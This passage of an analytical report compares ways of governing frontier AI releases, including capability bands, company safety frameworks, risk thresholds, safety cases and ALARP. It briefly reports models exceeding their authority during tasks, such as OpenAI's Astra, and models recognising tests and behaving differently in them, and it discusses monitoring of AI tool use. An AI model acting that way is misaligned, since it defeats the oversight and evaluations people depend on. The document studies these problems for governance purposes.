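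If a rating can only be changed upward, as in Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale, false alarms stay in place and may keep a useful model from people who need it. A developer could correct false alarms by running a better test, after committing to accept the result whether it raises or lowers the rating.

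## Arguments for and against capability bands

A better rubric makes it more likely that a model is placed in the right band, but it doesn't show whether developers should base decisions on capability bands at all. Supporters say that bands make companies more disciplined and let others check on them. Critics reply that capability is the wrong thing to measure, or that companies have too much freedom to decide what the measurements mean.

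### Promises made in advance

By the time a developer has test results for a new model, it has already paid for the training, and rivals may be about to release their own models. The developer can then easily find reasons why the risk is acceptable. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) therefore describes a practice in which companies set thresholds and safeguards in advance and are prepared to pause if the safeguards aren't ready. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, consider such thresholds one of the few things that might make a company refuse to release a model.

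But a company can also drop its own promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Stelling and colleagues found quieter changes at two other companies. Google DeepMind removed the example "2x" from its threshold for accelerating AI research, and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI had promised outside red-teaming of its safeguards, but six months later said only that it "may" show outside red teams fuller versions of its publications. Neither company clearly justified its changes, though their practices may have stayed the same.

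The Astra case is better evidence for bands. OpenAI wrote its current definition of Critical in April 2025 and was still using it sixteen months later, when doing so was expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter controls caused significant costs and delays to research. The Hugging Face incident was another reason for those controls, so it is unclear how much the band contributed. Publishing a band at least makes it easier to notice if a developer later weakens it, because anyone can compare the old text with the new one.

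### A common language

Bands could also help companies and governments understand each other. OpenAI argues, in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, that international standards can create shared definitions of good evidence and agreed baselines for safeguards. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that companies report a model's expected capability level, planned dates and planned compute before training begins, which could let governments prepare before the model exists.

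Most companies' frameworks pair capability thresholds with safeguards, but the companies do not yet share the same thresholds, so a model can be above one company's and below another's. In November 2026, three years after companies began publishing frameworks, OpenAI wrote that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards.

A single measure might be easier to compare. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and not to cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. He did not specify the first limit. He accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to a TechCrunch report cited by InfoCom, a Greek technology site.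 Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, so a shared measure would still need someone independent to do the measuring.

### Less work on weaker models

Third, bands save effort because a developer can reserve thorough tests for models that reach a threshold, as in METR's template. OpenAI made a similar saving in August. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new monitoring applied to training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI extended it to all of Astra's tool use after the 7 August assessment. If the monitored work were a quarter of a company's total computing, the 20% overhead of monitoring would add 5% to the total.

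A cheap screen can miss a specialised model, though, and the saving gives developers a reason to keep their models just below the line.

### Decisions that outsiders can check

If a company publishes both a threshold and its response, outsiders can check whether it kept its word. California's SB 53 gives such commitments some legal force, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. However, Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law could also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since those that promise less are harder to violate.

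Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each criterion one of seven scores, from 0% if the framework didn't mention the subject to 100% if it met the highest possible standard. One researcher scored governance and another scored everything else, then two more reviewed the results. The overall score is a weighted average in which four groups of criteria count equally.

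Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, which suggests that stronger commitments are feasible. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the highest of 12 scores on a criterion is more likely to be one that the researchers overestimated.

Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for clearly describing how they decide whether to proceed with a model. But the companies seldom specify what evidence would require a particular decision. Many use phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development, and none scored above 10% for setting a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum jailbreak rate.

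Independent oversight was even weaker. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% for internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Supporters of discretion argue that nobody can anticipate every model. Altman and Brockman accept that interpreting even common standards will require judgement. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, thinks a company's culture matters more than specific rules, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. He argues that OpenAI moves too fast to take enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

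Robinson's point is a reason to want careful people applying the rules, but outsiders can't inspect a company's culture as they can its written rules. Discretionary wording is still common at important points in those rules. In its November account of stage reviews, for example, OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group.

### The study is a composite score too

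The averages that Stelling and colleagues calculated raise the same problems as any other composite score. The table shows six of the 12 companies.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
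| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |

Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, but without the governance column OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. Doubling the weight on risk treatment would put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. xAI and NVIDIA tie at 16%, although xAI gets almost no credit for safeguards and makes up for it with better scores for identifying and analysing risks.

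Small differences in rank therefore mean little. But no company could average more than 50% under any weighting of the four columns, because none scored above 50% in any of them.

The scores also measure documents rather than conduct. A company could gain points by writing firmer promises that it doesn't keep, while one with good unpublished practices would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced, and they disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third. Nobody releases or withholds a model based on these totals, so these faults matter less than they would in a release rubric. The scores for individual criteria are more useful than the totals, especially because the researchers published their reasons for each one.

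### Capability as a proxy for harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk, because harm also depends on how many malicious people can use a model, how skilled and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. It also argues that companies mostly ask whether a capability could cause a disaster, not how likely that is, which can make thresholds too strict.

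A band can also understate a model's risk. If more criminals learn to use AI agents, an existing model becomes more dangerous without changing bands. Ten of the 12 companies in the framework study scored 10% or less for tracking such changes.

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless favour capability thresholds for most decisions today, because testers can measure what a model does far more reliably than they can predict how much harm it will cause. This is a good reason to use capability to trigger action, but it doesn't justify ignoring everything else when choosing the response.

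### When rivals set the standard

Several companies allow themselves to consider competitors' behaviour when they assess risk or choose safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others drops too. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum's counterargument that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while less careful ones carry on.

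How far standards could fall depends on how the clauses are worded. Suppose two companies take turns revising their policies, each time allowing 10% more risk than the other currently accepts. After ten revisions, the accepted risk would be about 2.6 times the original. OpenAI's clause rules out this pattern because it requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival. There is little evidence yet of how companies use these clauses.

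### Aiming below the cut-off

A published cut-off gives developers an incentive to train or test their models so that they score just below it. Outside testers and secret test questions make this harder. Expert judgement of the whole record also helps, but it leaves more of the decision to discretion.

A company can also remove a threshold instead of adjusting the model. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyber tests. The final framework, published that August, had no such thresholds. The order of events doesn't prove why xAI removed them, but it shows that an exact threshold offers little protection when the company can delete it.

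Models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them, which weakens any decision that depends on test results.

### Behaviour outside the model's authority

Capability bands don't measure whether a model that can follow its instructions sometimes exceeds them, which is why OpenAI's bands could not distinguish GPT-6.1 Astra from its predecessor. Defenders of the bands usually argue that capability limits the damage, because a model that can't break into a server won't do so, whatever its tendencies. This argument works well for weak models but becomes less convincing as models improve.

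A developer could add a threshold for behaviour, but rare failures are hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a model exceeds its authority in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, testers would need to run about 30,000 independent tasks with no failures, and the result would apply only to tasks like those in the test. In the framework study, the companies' existing plans had a median score of 6% for measures against loss of control, the lowest for any kind of safeguard.

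### Limits on risk itself

The most direct alternative is a risk threshold. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues argue that with similar limits for AI, companies could measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and so divide their safety spending more consistently. They also argue that setting a limit in advance would make it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

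The main obstacle is that AI risk estimates are very unreliable. A company that must stay under a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. Someone also has to weigh possible deaths against a model's benefits, which is a moral and political choice. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make it.

For now, they propose using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A developer or regulator would choose an acceptable level of risk, model the routes from a capability to harm, and work out where the capability would push risk over the limit. For one route of attack, the calculation could look like this:

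allowed increase in success rate = limit on added deaths per year / (attempts per year × deaths per success)

Suppose the limit is 10 added deaths a year, attackers make two attempts a year, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The model would be allowed to raise the attackers' chance of success by at most 10 / (2 × 1,000), or 0.5 percentage points. Experts would then judge what test result corresponds to that increase, and the developer would set its capability threshold at that result. If attackers made 20 attempts a year, the allowed increase would be 0.05 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but estimates of the number of attempts could easily differ by a factor of ten.

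This approach ties the capability line to harm, and an absolute limit stays the same even if a competitor is careless. It can also cover a model's own misbehaviour as another route to harm, although nobody has good probabilities for that. It still leaves room for discretion, but in making the estimates rather than in interpreting the test results. People can at least argue about the number of attempts before there is a finished model to sell.

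No company in the framework study had defined its risk tolerance as a combination of likelihood and severity. OpenAI and xAI both put figures on the harm, but neither paired those figures with an acceptable probability. xAI's figures for misuse were more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

### Making a safety case

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that the method comes from other safety-critical industries. For AI, a developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability, that safeguards would prevent harm anyway, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The last argument directly addresses the model's behaviour, which capability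 bands do not measure.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, though OpenAI has since introduced reviews for those stages.

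According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a staff member who did not help write the case looks for flaws in it and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and a newly discovered flaw that could invalidate the case triggers plans to pause the affected runs.

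These vetoes are stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's power to recommend, but everyone involved works for OpenAI. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes too. He also thinks a prevented attempt at misbehaviour should count as an incident. He considers the list worth implementing in full, but doubts it would be an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

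A safety case leaves even more room for judgement than a band, because someone has to decide whether a long argument is convincing. It is also harder to compare across companies. Outside reviewers can help, and OpenAI says that its embedded assessors' work complements its safety cases. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo Research's terms, which let OpenAI redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz objects that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. These terms still go further than the frameworks in the study, none of which protected outside findings from interference.

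### Responses that increase gradually

Bands can turn a small difference in capability into a large difference in treatment. Several industries avoid this by requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a rule Koessler and colleagues describe. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between limits like these, an operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

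Suppose a regulator counted a cost as grossly disproportionate when it exceeded five times the benefit. A monitoring system costs $20 million a year and prevents 10% of the expected harm. For a model with an expected harm of $100 million a year, the benefit is $10 million, so the developer has to install it. For a model with an expected harm of $10 million, the benefit is only $1 million, so the developer doesn't have to. More safeguards become mandatory as models become more dangerous, but no single threshold triggers them all.

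This reduces the reward for staying just below a cut-off, and it can take account of harm and behaviour as well as capability. But it relies on the same uncertain estimates as a risk threshold. Critics have also called ALARP vague and said it encourages excessive caution. Outsiders would struggle to check a claim that a safeguard was disproportionately expensive. Some responses can't increase gradually, since a developer either publishes a model's weights or doesn't.

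### Combining the approaches

Few advocates want to rely on one approach alone. Koessler and colleagues would base most decisions on capability thresholds for now, use risk estimates to inform both the thresholds and the final choice, and give those estimates more weight as they improve. The nuclear industry's version of ALARP also combines approaches, with fixed limits at either end and a sliding requirement between them.

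OpenAI favours capability thresholds that determine when a developer must demonstrate its safeguards, and safety cases as a way to demonstrate them. According to Mint, Altman also wants developers to agree on how to red-team the kinds of evidence each uses, and to have shared norms for testing safety cases by the time a model is first used.

Newman and colleagues are more concerned with who sets the thresholds. They recommend including safety margins and choosing the thresholds with governments, academics and civil society. They don't consider industry bodies independent, because those bodies get nearly all their funding from the leading developers.

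Stelling and colleagues use a model framework in which a company pairs each danger threshold with a measurable target for its safeguards, justifies each pair by modeling the risk, and pauses if it misses the target. This approach would give outsiders the most to check, but no company in their study scored above 50% for showing that its thresholds and safeguards together keep risk within an acceptable limit.
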